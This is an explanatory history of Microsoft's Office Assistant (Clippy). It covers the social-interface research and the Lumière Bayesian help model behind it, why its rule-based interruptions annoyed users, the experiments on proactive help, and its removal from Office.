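# Clippy, the Microsoft Office Assistant (1997–2007)

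## What was the Office Assistant, and why did Microsoft build it?

The Office Assistant was an animated help feature in Microsoft Office, the suite that includes Word and Excel. Microsoft introduced it in Office 97, kept it through Office 2003 and removed it in Office 2007. A cartoon character answered typed questions, gave tips and sometimes offered help without being asked. Users could choose from several characters. The default was a paperclip with eyes and eyebrows, officially named Clippit, though nearly everyone calls it Clippy.

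Microsoft finished Office 97 on 18 November 1996, and its chairman, Bill Gates, announced this at a launch in Las Vegas that day (transcript in *Office Assistant Demonstration*, 1996). Shops began selling it on 16 January 1997. Microsoft's press release that day put the number of Office users at 55 million (Microsoft, 1997), so a change to Office's help system would reach many people.

### What a user saw

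When a user opened Word 97, a small rectangular window containing the character appeared on top of the document. Tandy Trower, who spent 28 years at Microsoft and founded its user interface design team, recalls in *Bob and Beyond* (2010) that after installation the character blocked the program until the user acknowledged it.

The Assistant had a box for questions in everyday language, such as "How do I print sideways?" The software picked out the important words, compared them with an index and listed the help topics that fitted best. It also tracked what the user had just done. At the Las Vegas launch, a Microsoft presenter, John Vail, sorted a list in Excel and then clicked on the character, which brought up topics about sorting. After he chose the print command, cancelled, and chose it again, clicking on the character brought up advice on printing problems.

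The Assistant also offered help without being asked. When Vail typed "Sunday, Monday, Tuesday" into a spreadsheet, a tip appeared about an Excel feature that users might not know. When he typed "Dear Sam" in Word and pressed Enter, the character asked whether he wanted help with the letter. Answering "yes" opened the Letter Wizard, a series of dialog boxes for laying out a letter.

Even users who ignored all this kept seeing the character, because Microsoft also had it deliver the program's ordinary alerts, such as asking whether to save a file or reporting that the spelling check was complete. Earlier help tools had not interrupted daily work in this way. Steven Sinofsky, a former leader of the Office team, calls making the character deliver these alerts the riskiest bet in the whole feature in _042. Clippy, The F*cking Clown_, a chapter of his memoir _Hardcore Software_.

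Between messages the character blinked, smiled and perked up if typing stopped for a while. Most characters did a little dance when the user saved a file. They moved aside when the text reached them. Users could change the character, reduce its activity or turn it off.

The Assistant therefore combined two kinds of help in one character. *Help on request* appears only when the user types a question or clicks on the character. *Proactive help*, such as the tips and the letter offer, appears without a request.

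### The guru down the hall

Sinofsky's explanation for the feature begins with the failure of graphical menus and the mouse to make software as easy as promised. They made each command easier to reach, but the number of commands kept growing. Word gained bullets and numbering, then many options for styling and ordering paragraphs, then footnotes, endnotes and hanging indents. To compensate, Microsoft added printed manuals, tutorials, step-by-step wizards and a tip of the day, until the help needed its own overview. Customers wrote in to ask for features that Office already had.

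Nearly every workplace had an Office "guru" who had mastered the programs, and colleagues who needed help with a table or a formula asked that person. Microsoft's *Chapter 2*, part of a guide to Office 97 for organisations, describes the Assistant as modelled on this kind of person, "the departmental expert".

Microsoft had commercial reasons to care. Its applications brought in $3.58 billion in 1995, compared with $2.36 billion for the division that made Windows, and Sinofsky says that early affection for Office was turning into resentment as less expert customers arrived. More such customers were coming, as the share of households with a personal computer rose from 23 to 37 percent between 1993 and 1997, according to SIGCIS's *A Light-Hearted Interlude with Clippy*, a historian's note. Gates told the launch audience that with every release Microsoft also tried to reduce the number of customers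 who had to phone for support.

So the team set out to build the guru into the software, and Sinofsky divides a guru's work into three parts.

A guru understands questions in the asker's own words, and knows that someone who wants to "hide the elephants in Word" means the ¶ signs that mark the ends of paragraphs. Microsoft had already released software for this kind of matching, the Answer Wizard, with Office 95. In Microsoft's earlier blog post *More about learning from the past*, Sinofsky recalls a user who asked how to send Christmas cards to all her contacts. The Assistant pointed her to "mail merge", a term she could hardly have guessed.

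A good guru also watches over the user's shoulder and notices which step went wrong. The team wanted Office to follow a user's recent actions and suggest a relevant help topic, either unprompted or when the user pressed the help key. They drew on Lumière, a Microsoft Research project on inferring what software users need. Sinofsky found this the hardest part to deliver. Human gurus have the same difficulty, because too little help leaves the program frustrating and too much makes the user want to hand over the keyboard.

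The last part was a calming personality. Many people found computers intimidating and blamed themselves when something failed. Sinofsky told the software company Notion that, according to the research his team relied on, people stop blaming themselves and question the machine more freely when the interface is less strident. This was the argument for a *social interface*, which presents software as a character on the theory that people treat computers as they treat other people.

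### From Microsoft Bob to Office

Microsoft's consumer division had been trying out this idea for several years. Its children's programs Creative Writer and Fine Artist had a purple guide called McZee, through whom the child did everything. Next came Microsoft Bob, a home product that Gates presented in Las Vegas in January 1995. Bob covered Windows with a picture of a house. Terry Winograd's *Profile 7. Microsoft Bob* describes a room with a burning fire, where a calendar, a checkbook and a notebook each opened a program. Animated guides replaced dialog boxes, and Bob's designers matched the wording to each guide's personality. Hopper the bunny might gently suggest that the user save a file, while Ruby the parrot might squawk that the user had forgotten to.

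Karen Fries, who helped lead the project, had compared modern software to a supermarket aisle with too many cereals. She argued that a good restaurant has an equally long menu but also has waiters. Her proposal drew on the work of two Stanford professors of communication, Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, who had found that people apply social rules to machines. Trower describes an experiment in which people took a survey on a computer and then rated the experience on either the same computer or a different one. Those who used the same computer gave more positive ratings, just as people are kinder about someone to that person's face, even though they knew the machine was not human.

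Bob lasted about a year. Many adults found it childish and condescending, and users who needed a function that only Windows offered had to leave Bob's house-themed interface and could not always get back. The idea behind it was better regarded. According to Technologizer's *The Bob Chronicles* (2010), even the sceptics of 1995 seemed to accept that Bob previewed where interfaces were going.

Trower says the Office group took over Bob's code and drew its own characters. Sinofsky's team concluded from Bob that an entire cartoon world would not work, and certainly not in Office. It left the menus as they were and put the character beside them.

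Sinofsky, however, dates the first user tests of the Assistant to early 1994, a year before Bob's launch, so the two projects must have overlapped, and the team can only have learned from Bob's failure partway through its work on the Assistant. He and Trower also explain the Assistant's little window differently. Trower traces it to Bob's code, while Sinofsky says the team wanted a character without a border, like Bob's, but could not manage one on top of ordinary Windows programs. Both may be right, since Bob, unlike Office, had the whole screen to itself.

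### Did Microsoft misread the research?

Alan Cooper is a software designer often called the father of the programming language Visual Basic. In television remarks transcribed by the forum user DonHopkins, he calls Clippy the result of "a really tragic misunderstanding" of profound research by Nass and Reeves, which had shown that people already react to computers as if to people. Microsoft inferred that computers should have faces. Cooper argues that designers don't need to add a face, because people react this way without one.

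The logic of this criticism is hard to fault, because the survey experiment produced its effect without a cartoon and so cannot show that a cartoon would help. The criticism is weaker as history, because Microsoft dealt directly with the researchers. Sinofsky says that Nass and Reeves consulted for the Office team. They had already advised on Bob. In *Social science research influences computer product design*, a January 1995 release from Stanford University News Service, Reeves recalls a December 1992 talk at which the two told Microsoft to make its software "social and natural". He adds that every character needs a way to greet the user, get attention and give praise. A former Microsoft employee, commenting on Hardcore Software, remembers Nass and Reeves supplying evidence without ever arguing for or against a social interface, which is hard to reconcile with Reeves's 1995 account.

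Microsoft used Nass and Reeves's research but did not always apply it well. Nass said at an IBM workshop in 1996 that Bob's characters had been "way over the top", and that the best companions are there when wanted and absent when not. Trower makes a similar complaint about Office. One of its characters, the Genius, looked like Einstein and sneezed when the user asked it to leave. Nass and Reeves argued that people expect better manners from a character the more human it looks, so by their theory the sneeze was a mistake.

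Nass later tried to show that Clippy's problem was its manners. In 1998 Microsoft asked him for evidence that Clippy could be improved. His version, described in *How I Made Clippy Lovable*, asked after each suggestion whether it had helped. If the user clicked "no", Clippy said it was angry too, opened an email of complaint to Microsoft and urged the user to be tougher. Nass showed this version to 25 people, and virtually all of them loved it. Because the paperclip still had its face and the help was no better, this is evidence against Cooper's view that the face was the error. The evidence is weak, since Nass reports no comparison with a faceless version, and people who enjoy a joke in a demonstration may tire of it within a month of office work.

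### Choosing a paperclip

Kevan Atteberry, an illustrator who had worked on Microsoft Bob, drew Clippy. According to a magazine profile quoted by 512 Pixels, he sketched the paperclip in pencil and then digitised it on a Macintosh. Atteberry told Vice that there were about 250 candidate characters, 15 or 20 of them his. The project worked with social psychologists from Stanford for six months to narrow them down, using focus groups and other methods, and the paperclip ranked as the most trusted, engaging and endearing. The ranking only compared the characters with each other, so it did not show whether people wanted any of them on the screen while they worked.

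Sinofsky describes the tests as the most intensive his group had yet run on a feature. Staff varied how large, noisy and lively the character was and how often it appeared, and they flew to Japan and Europe to repeat the sessions. Sam Hobson, the lead program manager, took boards covered with characters to shopping malls. Everyone had a favourite and few agreed, so Office included a gallery of characters. Japan had particular influence because it supplied nearly a third of Office profits. The Japanese edition gained a dolphin and a female office worker, who made some people at headquarters uneasy. In *Clippy*, Sinofsky and Chen (2019) mention a stern letter from Microsoft's Japanese office objecting to characters with four fingers.

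Two accounts of the results conflict. Sinofsky says that praise was more common than anyone would now believe. Roz Ho, another former Microsoft executive, says in a documentary quoted by Neowin that focus groups "came back kind of negative", and that most of the women thought the characters were too male and felt leered at. Both were speaking years later, and there were so many sessions in so many places that they may be accurately remembering different ones. Sinofsky himself says that technically expert users often disliked the Assistant on sight, or said politely that it was not for them but might suit somebody else. Short sessions were also unlikely to show whether people would find such programs boring after a while, which Reeves had called an open question in the Stanford release.

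Gates had his doubts much earlier. When the team demonstrated how the Assistant would guide a user through making a chart, he parodied it with a sketch in which a clown pops up and the user keeps clicking "next" on it until he only wants it out of the way. He repeated the routine for years. The programmers named the feature "tfc" in their code after his phrase for it, "the fucking clown", although one of them says it officially stood for "The Friendly Character". Still, Gates let the team go ahead, and Nass says he also imagined selling Clippy mugs and T-shirts.

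On stage at the Las Vegas launch, Gates played a skeptic and asked, "What if I don't like the Genius?" Vail showed him the settings that made the Assistant quieter, then went through the other characters and chose Power Pup, a dog.

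## How did the research decide when to help, and what did Microsoft ship instead?

Lumière, the research project behind the Assistant's over-the-shoulder help, began in 1993 under Eric Horvitz. He and his colleagues built a prototype for Excel, Lumière/Excel, and first showed it to the Office division in January 1994. Microsoft never sold the prototype. The fullest account is *The Lumière Project* (1998), by Horvitz, Breese and colleagues.

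The researchers distinguished a user's *goal*, the task at hand, from the user's *need*, information or an automatic action that would make the task quicker or easier. Someone whose goal is to make a chart may need to learn where the chart command is, or may need no help.

### The experts behind the screen

Before building the software, the researchers tested how well people could work out what help users needed. With psychologists from Microsoft's usability laboratory, they ran a "Wizard of Oz" study, in which a hidden person plays the part of a machine. Users with varying experience of Excel worked through spreadsheet tasks. The researchers told them that an experimental help system would follow their work and occasionally guess how to help. The advice came from experts in another, soundproofed room, who watched each user's screen and typed suggestions that appeared on a second monitor.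 The experts did not know which tasks the researchers had set.

They could work out what users were trying to do, but with difficulty. They were usually unsure of the user's goal and whether a particular piece of help would be useful. Sometimes they understood the goal only after being confused for a while.

Wrong advice misled users, who read it carefully and often took it seriously even though they knew the system was experimental. Many began trying out the features it mentioned. Experts who saw this on the screen took it as a sign that they had guessed right, and sent more advice of the same kind. With practice, the experts offered advice less readily, broke it into small steps and phrased it conditionally ("if you are trying to do x, then...").

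Horvitz and colleagues report all this without numbers, so the paper doesn't show how often the advice was wrong. But the study did find that users may follow a suggestion because they are lost, so an automatic helper can't treat compliance as proof that it guessed correctly.

### From mouse movements to probabilities

The study also showed which clues the experts relied on. A user hunting for a command opens one menu after another, or clicks on parts of the screen that do nothing. A user who is stuck may stop suddenly after working steadily, or linger over one object. Undoing a command, or closing a dialog box straight after opening it, suggests an unwanted result. The experts also noticed when people took more steps than a task needed. The document's content also provided clues, but the first versions of Lumière had little of the common-sense knowledge needed to interpret it.

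Excel did not supply this information in a usable form, so the researchers needed its developers' help to make a special version that reported menu visits, the opening and closing of dialog boxes, and the selection of cells and charts. They then wrote a small programming language for turning streams of these events into meaningful actions. One instruction detected events that happened in a certain order within a set time, and another detected when the user had done nothing for a given number of seconds. Designers could combine these instructions to define actions such as a pause after scrolling, or patterns that the team called "menu surfing" and "mouse meandering". The software could also adjust its time limits to match the user's pace.

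These actions fed a *Bayesian user model*, a network of probabilities that links what a user does to what the user probably wants. It is named after Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability as evidence arrives. In one part of the network, inexperience and a difficult task made a user more likely to want help, and wanting help made the user more likely to pause and to search through several menus. The network also allowed for pauses caused by unrelated distractions. Experts supplied the probabilities by judgement.

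Old actions gradually lost their influence. For certain actions, the experts set how long the action kept its full weight as a clue and how quickly that weight then declined, such as by halving after a given number of further actions. Eventually the action counted no more than if it had never happened.

Lumière/Excel covered about 40 problems that Excel users run into. If the user typed a question, the software searched it for about 600 terms, estimated which problems those terms suggested, and combined the result with its estimate from the user's actions. It also accounted for the user's skill, using any experience level the user had stated and a lasting record of the tasks they had completed and the help topics they had read.

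The software used all this to rank the possible problems by probability. It separately estimated how likely the user was to welcome help at that moment, and used that estimate to decide whether to interrupt.

A simplified calculation shows how such an estimate can work. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from Lumière. Suppose there is a 0.10 chance that a user wants help, which means odds of 1 to 9. The user then searches through several menus, which is four times as likely for someone who wants help as for someone who doesn't. Next the user pauses, which is twice as likely for someone who wants help. If the two clues are independent, each one multiplies the odds:

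1/9 × 4 × 2 = 8/9

Odds of 8 to 9 correspond to a probability of 8/17, or about 0.47. The menu search alone would have raised the probability only to 0.31.

Independence here means that users who search the menus are no more likely to pause than users who don't, both among those who want help and among those who don't want it. This is doubtful, since people often pause to read a menu they have just opened. If the clues overlap in this way, the calculation counts some of the evidence twice and 0.47 is too high.

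### When is an interruption worth it?

Whether 0.47 is high enough to justify an interruption depends on what the user stands to gain or lose. Let B be the gain from help that the user wants, and C the cost of an interruption that the user doesn't want. Staying silent counts as zero. If p is the probability that the user wants help, an interruption gains B with probability p and costs C with probability 1 − p. On average it is worthwhile when

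pB > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to p > C/(B + C).

The right-hand side is the *interruption threshold*. If B is 3 and C is 2, the threshold is 0.40, so the software should offer help when the probability that the user wants it is 0.47. An unwanted interruption is more disruptive if the user is concentrating hard. If that raises C to 6, the threshold rises to 0.67 and the software should stay silent, although the evidence that the user wants help is the same. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) derives the threshold in a more general form by assigning a value to each of four outcomes: the software acts or does not act, and the user has or does not have the goal.

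Users of Lumière/Excel set the threshold directly, so they did not have to put numbers on B and C. Every window of unrequested advice included a slider that ran between "bother me less" and "bother me more", which Horvitz calls a "volume control" in *Lumiere Project*, his web page about the research. Choosing a threshold still implies a judgement about B and C. A user who sets it at 0.67 is treating an unwanted interruption as twice as bad as wanted help is good.

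In one example, a user searched several menus, selected the whole spreadsheet and paused. The probability passed the threshold and a small window of suggestions appeared, without taking control away from the spreadsheet. If the user ignored the window, its title changed to "Sorry for the Bother..." and it disappeared. The software did not offer help again until its ranking of the most likely problems changed. It could also wait until the end of the session to recommend topics to read about.

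All of this limited the damage from a bad guess, which the Wizard of Oz study had shown to be considerable. The 1998 paper does not measure how often users welcomed the prototype's offers.

### The Answer Wizard

The part of Lumière that interpreted typed questions shipped first, as the Answer Wizard in Office 95. In his memoir, *Heckerthoughts* (2023), David Heckerman, another of the researchers, traces it to his first days at Microsoft. He wanted to make a graph in Excel, but the help system did not recognise the word "graph" because the Excel term was "chart". Within days he met Erich Finkelstein and Sam Hobson from the Office side, who had been thinking about the same problem.

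A list of synonyms would have dealt with "graph", but many words point to several possible problems, some more strongly than others. Heckerman and Horvitz describe a method based on probabilities in *Inferring Informational Goals from Free-Text Queries* (1998). Usability specialists estimated how likely a person with a given problem was to use each word. The software then combined the estimates for the words in a question to rank the help topics. To keep the work manageable, the method assumed that the user had one problem at a time, and it ignored word order and unfamiliar words.

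The researchers then relaxed some of these simplifications. They grouped expressions such as "erase", "kill" and "get rid of" under deletion. They also made the prototype distinguish "a chart", which the user probably wants to create, from "this chart", which must already exist, so people who asked about changing a chart saw fewer topics about making one.

For Word alone, the full version contained over 1,000 topics, 5,000 terms and 145,000 links between them. A full-time specialist completed about 40 topics a week, so the Word model would have taken one person at least 25 weeks, not including translation into twelve other languages.

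Microsoft required a good answer among the top five results for at least 99 percent of a set of test questions. In studies with users, who could rephrase a question up to three times, the figure was about 75 percent. Many failures occurred because people typed a single vague word. The developers also used the test questions to check the system as they built it, which probably accounts for some of the gap. Even so, 75 percent was a respectable result for 1995, and the research on interruptions has no measured result to compare with it.

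### What Office 97 left out

Office 97 used the character as the interface to this question-answering system and added some of Lumière's analysis of users' actions. The 1998 paper describes how the product differed from the prototype, and Horvitz's web page describes the separate rules for tips.

| | Lumière/Excel | Office Assistant in Office 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Range | About 40 problems in Excel | Up to thousands of goals in each program, modelled in less depth |
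| User's skill | Lasting profile, updated as the user worked | No lasting profile and no estimate of skill |
| User's actions | Combinations of actions over time | A small set of simple actions, and only the most recent |
| Typed questions | Combined with evidence from actions | Analysed separately from actions |
| Bayesian results | Shown on request, or when the probability passed the user's threshold | Shown only on request |
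| Unrequested tips | Chosen by the Bayesian model | Produced by separate rules |

The product covered far more of each program than the research prototype, and it used detailed information about the current document and view. But when someone typed a question, the Assistant ignored what that person had just been doing. For example, a user who had been struggling with a chart and then asked "How do I change the colour?" would get an answer based only on those words.

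Microsoft simplified the Assistant partly because of hardware limits. A former Microsoft employee, commenting on Hardcore Software, calls Clippy "dumb as a post" by later standards and recalls that it had little data to work with and that many PCs were short of memory.

In May 1997, Horvitz told the online magazine Salon that the Assistant was "very much a first pass" and quite limited compared with the research. According to Salon's *Tough Room for the 'Toons*, the Assistant's optional periodic tips were essentially random.

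The most consequential change was to proactive help. Lumière/Excel used probabilities to decide whether to interrupt. In Office 97, the Bayesian analysis ran only after the user asked for help, and the interruptions that made Clippy notorious came from simple rules that brought the character forward with tips.

### Why the letter rule failed

Under the best-known rule-based trigger, Clippy offered help with a letter whenever a user began one with "Dear" and a name. Word already showed a tip in a yellow bar across the top of the screen when this happened, so the team thought it acceptable for the character to make the offer. Sinofsky now regards this as the feature's decisive mistake.

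The rule was a very good guess about the user's goal, because someone who types "Dear Sam" is almost certainly writing a letter. But it included no estimate of whether the user needed help, and most people can write a letter without it. Suppose, again for illustration, that one letter writer in ten wants help with the layout. Then even when the user is certainly writing a letter, the probability that they want help is only 0.10, far below the 0.40 threshold in the earlier example.

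A person who types a greeting and moves to the next line also shows none of the signs of trouble from the Wizard of Oz study, such as hunting through menus, pausing or undoing something. Tuohy (2004) complained in a mailing-list message, *IA and the MS Office Paperclip*, that the Assistant might recognise a letter but usually could not tell what its writer was trying to do.

Even users who wanted help gained little from it. Sinofsky calls the Letter Wizard incredibly complicated, and most of its options went unused. B in the formula was therefore small, which is a reason to interrupt less often.

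### Why did Microsoft drop the Bayesian trigger?

The Economist reported in 2001 that Microsoft had judged the Bayesian trigger too cautious and replaced it with a cruder one so that the paperclip would appear more often. According to the magazine, Horvitz had wondered ever since whether he should have fought harder for the original. Horvitz writes on his web page that his group was concerned when it heard about the plan for rule-based tips, because it expected the tips to distract users. The group hoped that later versions would use its approach.

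Sinofsky gives a different explanation in Hardcore Software. He writes that the artificial intelligence "proved inadequate at the time" because Office had too many commands and too many decisions to make at any moment. He was hurt when Horvitz told The Economist that Office used too little of the technology, since "it was as much their work as our work".

These explanations conflict less than the bad feeling suggests. If the Bayesian trigger rarely had enough evidence to interrupt, its designers could have considered it properly careful while the Office team thought it failed to deliver the guru. Microsoft also had an obvious reason to want people to notice a major new feature.

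Not all the researchers objected to the character itself. Horvitz's group had made early animations of a character, and in a 1995 video on Microsoft's page for the Lumière paper, he discusses using the system to drive a social interface. Heckerman was less keen. When the designers showed him Clippy and said users could choose from several characters, he asked whether one could be the invisible man. Heckerman recalls that they understood what he meant and were not pleased.

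Documents from the period settle some of the dispute. The 1998 paper shows that Office 97 did not use Lumière's method for deciding when to interrupt, and Sinofsky does not deny this in his reply. The evidence supports Sinofsky's account of the shared work. Horvitz, Breese and colleagues applied for a patent on the technology in July 1996, titled *Intelligent user assistance facility*. The inventors include Hobson, from the Office team, and Adrian Klein, who managed the expansion of the Answer Wizard. In an earlier Microsoft blog post, Sinofsky also credits two new recruits in Office with connecting the researchers' ideas to the character.

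The two groups worked together on the technology, but Trower recalls that the Office group decided for itself which tasks the characters would offer to help with. His account fits Horvitz's, but both are recollections, and Trower wrote his thirteen years after the release. The claims that Microsoft found the Bayesian trigger too cautious, and that the researchers worried about the rules beforehand, also rest on what people said later. Horvitz made no such complaint in the 1997 Salon article, though an employee might well have kept it out of an interview about a new product. None of the participants cites a test in which the same users tried both triggers.

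## Why did so many users dislike it, and how was it withdrawn?

Within months of the launch, users were complaining about the Assistant in internet newsgroups, including one of Microsoft's own. In complaints that Salon collected in May 1997, users called the characters "obnoxious", "pesky" and "abysmally cheerful". One wrote that "after a couple of times, Mr. Paper Clip stops looking cute" and starts to look sinister. Another pointed out that people who click on "Help" are already irritated, so a winking, grinning cartoon feels like a slap in the face.

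Sinofsky replied that newsgroup comments were the least representative evidence Microsoft had. He told Salon that overall feedback on the Assistant was "very positive" and that several companies had said they were upgrading to Office 97 because of it.

He was right that people who post complaints in newsgroups are not a random sample of users, but neither are companies that praise a product to its maker, and the managers who approve an upgrade may not speak for their staff. A former Microsoft employee, commenting on Hardcore Software, describes visiting an investment bank in San Francisco before work began on Office 2000. The bank's technology chief was irate about Clippy, which he thought was useless and made every PC more expensive by using up computing resources. The support staff in the cubicles outside his office all had the Assistant on their screens and loved it.

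Chris Pratley, another Microsoft manager, later described opinion as evenly split. He wrote that 50 percent approval was "not good enough" when a "significant chunk" of the other half felt strongly negative. The blogger Dennis Kennedy quoted him in May 2004, but the excerpt includes no survey data to support the figure, so it is best read as an insider's estimate.

Reviewers were much harsher than that. In a 2005 blog post for Microsoft, Sinofsky admitted that the press had "nearly universally panned" the Assistant, though letters still arrived from people who loved "the little guy". *End-user adoption of animated interface agents in everyday work applications* (Serenko, Bontis and Detlor, 2007) suggests one reason for the gap. In its survey of 261 people familiar with the real Office characters, those keen to try new technology tended to enjoy the characters less, while those who liked animated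 films enjoyed them more. People who write about software are usually keen on new technology. According to SIGCIS, experienced users also found Clippy condescending.

### Separating the causes

Clippy interrupted people, often gave poor advice, repeated itself, had a face and was hard to get rid of. A complaint about it therefore seldom shows which of these faults mattered most. Experiments can vary one fault at a time, but most of the relevant ones used a stand-in for Clippy, so their results apply to it only indirectly.

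For his undergraduate thesis, *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, Stanford student Luke Swartz interviewed Word users and ran an experiment with different on-screen helpers. He found that people's reactions depended on the helper's label, on whether it looked like a character, and on behaviour such as politeness and telling jokes. The label could also change how people interpreted the helper's looks and behaviour. Labels include those users already have in mind, so someone who thinks of such helpers as pests may judge the next one more harshly.

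The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip* (2005) reports Swartz's conclusion that both the concept of Clippy and its implementation were at fault. He thought a helper should leave users feeling in control and follow human etiquette, and that Clippy did neither. He considered its offer to help write letters its main fault. Some of his participants still found Clippy helpful or entertaining.

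### Do people mind being interrupted?

*Be Quiet?* (2003), a Georgia Tech study by Xiao, Catrambone and Stasko, tested what happens when a helper interrupts only with good advice. The researchers built a text editor without menus or mouse control, in which every command required a key combination. Forty-nine undergraduates watched a video about the commands and then made a series of corrections to a document.

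One group had a printed list of commands. The other students had a talking, animated face that answered spoken questions. A researcher in the next room secretly operated it. The face also gave 15 of these students unrequested tips. It could suggest a shortcut when a student was doing something the long way, or name the paste command just after a student had copied some text. It never repeated a tip or gave one about a command the student had already used or asked about.

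The tips did not make the students measurably faster, but 12 of the 15 liked them. They strongly agreed that the tips came at the right time. Among the 18 students whose helper only answered questions, just four liked the idea of adding tips. Xiao and colleagues suspected that experience with Clippy had prejudiced the rest. When asked about the real Assistant, the students were "decidedly negative", and one compared it to a stalker.

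So people don't automatically resent unrequested help. But this experiment suited a proactive helper unusually well. The students spent about 15 minutes with an unfamiliar editor, on tasks designed to make them need help, so they probably wanted tips. They could also ignore a spoken tip without moving anything out of the way. Someone typing a letter in Word usually knows how to do it, and Clippy's message covered part of the screen.

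Even good advice can be unwelcome if it comes too often. In *Need Help?* (2024), a study of AI programming assistants, only 47 percent of participants whose assistant made persistent suggestions preferred it to one that waited for questions, while participants tended to like the less persistent versions. Four of the ten players in *Oops, Not Now* (2026) disliked how an AI helper interrupted their game, although players rarely objected to what it said.

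### How much did bad advice matter?

The Georgia Tech group then made its helper less competent. In *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Agent Competence on User Performance*, Xiao, Stasko and Catrambone (2004) divided 51 undergraduates into five groups and again had a hidden person run the helper.

When half the answers to students' questions were wrong, students rated the answers 4.6 out of 7 for usefulness, compared with 6.4 when every answer was right. Irrelevant tips lowered ratings much less. When half the unrequested tips were irrelevant, students rated the tips 4.2, compared with 4.6 for a fully competent helper, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One student reasoned that even a human could not always guess what somebody else was trying to do.

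Xiao and colleagues concluded that people forgive bad tips more readily than bad answers because they don't expect a tip to be right every time. If so, Clippy's irrelevant tips may have done less damage than its critics assumed. Salon, for example, had argued that unrequested bad advice is much more annoying than no advice. But the experiment had only about ten students in each group, so it could have missed a real difference. Half the tips were still relevant, and the sessions averaged less than half an hour.

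The finding about wrong answers is more useful for understanding Clippy. In one group, the helper got two in five answers wrong but always answered correctly if the student immediately asked again. Students rated it 5.8, not significantly below the fully competent helper. Many of them blamed themselves for phrasing the question badly, a habit Sinofsky's team had hoped to cure. In another group, the helper got half its answers wrong and could repeat its mistakes, and all but one student complained about its usefulness.

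According to Nass, Clippy made this second kind of mistake. When a user rephrased a question after an unhelpful answer, Clippy gave the same answer.

### Why repetition made it worse

Nass judged Clippy as if it were a person, and called its behaviour "abysmal". It kept offering help with letters no matter how often the user refused, and it never learned the user's name or preferences. He writes that fixing these problems would have required advanced artificial intelligence, so he instead tried the version that complained to Microsoft. But a program can count refusals of the letter offer and stop after the third without any intelligence, though learning a user's preferences may have required it.

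SIGCIS reports Pratley's related diagnosis that Microsoft had optimised the Assistant for first-time use. A tip about an unfamiliar feature may be welcome once, but by the tenth time, the user knows about the feature and has decided not to use it. The tip is then almost certainly unwanted, yet just as disruptive as before.

This would explain why a feature that pleased many people in early tests became so unpopular. The Georgia Tech experiments could not have detected the effect, because they were short and their competent helper gave each tip only once. The evidence for this explanation comes mainly from users' complaints and Microsoft's own staff, but the explanation fits both the letter rule and the favourable reports from short sessions.

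### Was the paperclip itself the problem?

Experiments disagree about how much a helper's appearance matters. In *Anthropomorphic Agents as a UI Paradigm*, Catrambone, Stasko and Xiao (2002) compared lifelike and simpler helpers and found little difference in how people saw them. Whether participants were carrying out procedures or giving opinions made a much bigger difference.

In the 2004 experiment, by contrast, students who liked the helper's face tended to find the helper friendlier and more intelligent, and those who liked its voice tended to find it less annoying. The quality of its advice had no clear effect on these judgements. Students disagreed sharply about the face, which one found friendly and another compared to a zombie. The findings about the face and voice are only correlations, and students who already liked the helper may have rated its face more generously.

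Mental Floss' *Study Investigates Why We Hate Digital Assistants Like Clippy* describes a more direct comparison, in which people enjoyed a computer game less when their helper had humanlike features than when it was faceless, apparently because the humanlike helper made them feel less independent. This supports Alan Cooper's argument that Microsoft should not have added a face, although playing a game differs from office work.

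Among users of the real Assistant, some of the dislike was specific to the paperclip. In both the 2003 and 2004 experiments, four students said they preferred the Assistant as a cat or a dog. One kept the cat for amusement and expected no help from it. The happy support staff at the San Francisco bank had all chosen a cat, a dolphin or a robot. Changing the character did not improve the advice, so these people were reacting partly to Clippy's looks or manner. A former member of the Bob team, commenting on Hardcore Software, thought Clippy looked smug. But people who take the trouble to choose a character may already like having one, and choosing it may make them fonder of it.

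### Could users turn it off?

David Platt, who teaches programming at Harvard's extension school, wrote in *The Power of the Default* (2011) that users could always turn Clippy off by right-clicking on it or through the options menu. But Office Watch's *Microsoft revises Clippy history* says the option to turn it off did not work properly, and calls persistence Clippy's biggest problem.

Users could turn Clippy off, but it didn't always stay off. Pratley wrote that Microsoft had to fix "issues that made it come back sometimes", and he had no obvious reason to invent a fault in his own company's product. One Georgia Tech student called Clippy "hard to get rid of" and complained that it always came back. He finally typed "how do I make you go away?" into the Assistant's question box and got instructions.

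An unreliable off switch makes every other fault worse, because people who dislike the tips or the face cannot escape them. Giving people a choice may also have practical benefits. In the 2004 experiment, one group of ten students could use either the talking helper or a plain help screen. Three used only the helper, three only the screen, and four both. They averaged 519 keystrokes to issue their commands, while the groups that had only the helper averaged between 843 and 972.

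### From redesign to "Ex-Paperclip"

Microsoft kept the Assistant after the first complaints. In Office 2000, released in 1999, the company removed the small window around the character and made Clippy look more three-dimensional. A former employee recalls on Hardcore Software that the aim was to get the Assistant "out of the box" and make it more interactive. The designers had long wanted a character without a border, but none of the complaints in Salon had been about the window.

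On 11 April 2001, Microsoft (2001) announced that Office XP, due on 31 May, would leave the Assistant off unless the user turned it on. A product manager, Lisa Gurry, joked that Clippy was "quite down in the dumps" and was campaigning to get his old job back. A Microsoft website had cartoons of the unemployed paperclip, voiced by the comedian Gilbert Gottfried, and a game in which players attacked paperclips with office supplies.

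Platt recalls that Gates got a standing ovation at the launch for saying that XP stood for "Ex-Paperclip". A performer in a Clippy costume interrupted the event, and a giant magnet dragged him off the stage to cheers.

### Had Office become too easy to need Clippy?

Gurry's official explanation was that Office XP was "so easy to use that Clippy is no longer necessary". She credited two new features, smart tags and task panes. Smart tags were small buttons that appeared beside certain text and offered relevant actions, and task panes were panels of common commands at the side of the window. Both could point users to a feature without a talking character, so they did replace some of the Assistant's functions.

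This is hard to believe as a full explanation. Pratley attributed the change to the number of people who strongly disliked the Assistant. The advertising campaign also depended on that dislike, since a crowd would be unlikely to cheer the removal of a helper it had merely outgrown. Four years later, Sinofsky wrote in his Microsoft blog post that customers wanted to use powerful features they knew Office had but that remained "hidden". The Assistant was supposed to solve much the same problem, so Office XP can't have made the problem disappear.

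Microsoft's staff disagreed about what had gone wrong. In the passage that Kennedy quotes, Pratley writes that the researchers reportedly thought the idea was sound but Office's version was flawed. Many people in the Office group thought even an ideal version would have failed, while others believed a little more work could have made it useful to some people without annoying the rest.

### One checkbox

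Platt points out that the cheering in 2001 was about the default state of a single checkbox. The Assistant was still in Office, and anyone could turn it back on. But he argues that the default largely decides whether users are satisfied with a program, because few ever change it. Some don't know they can, and others are afraid of damaging a program that works.

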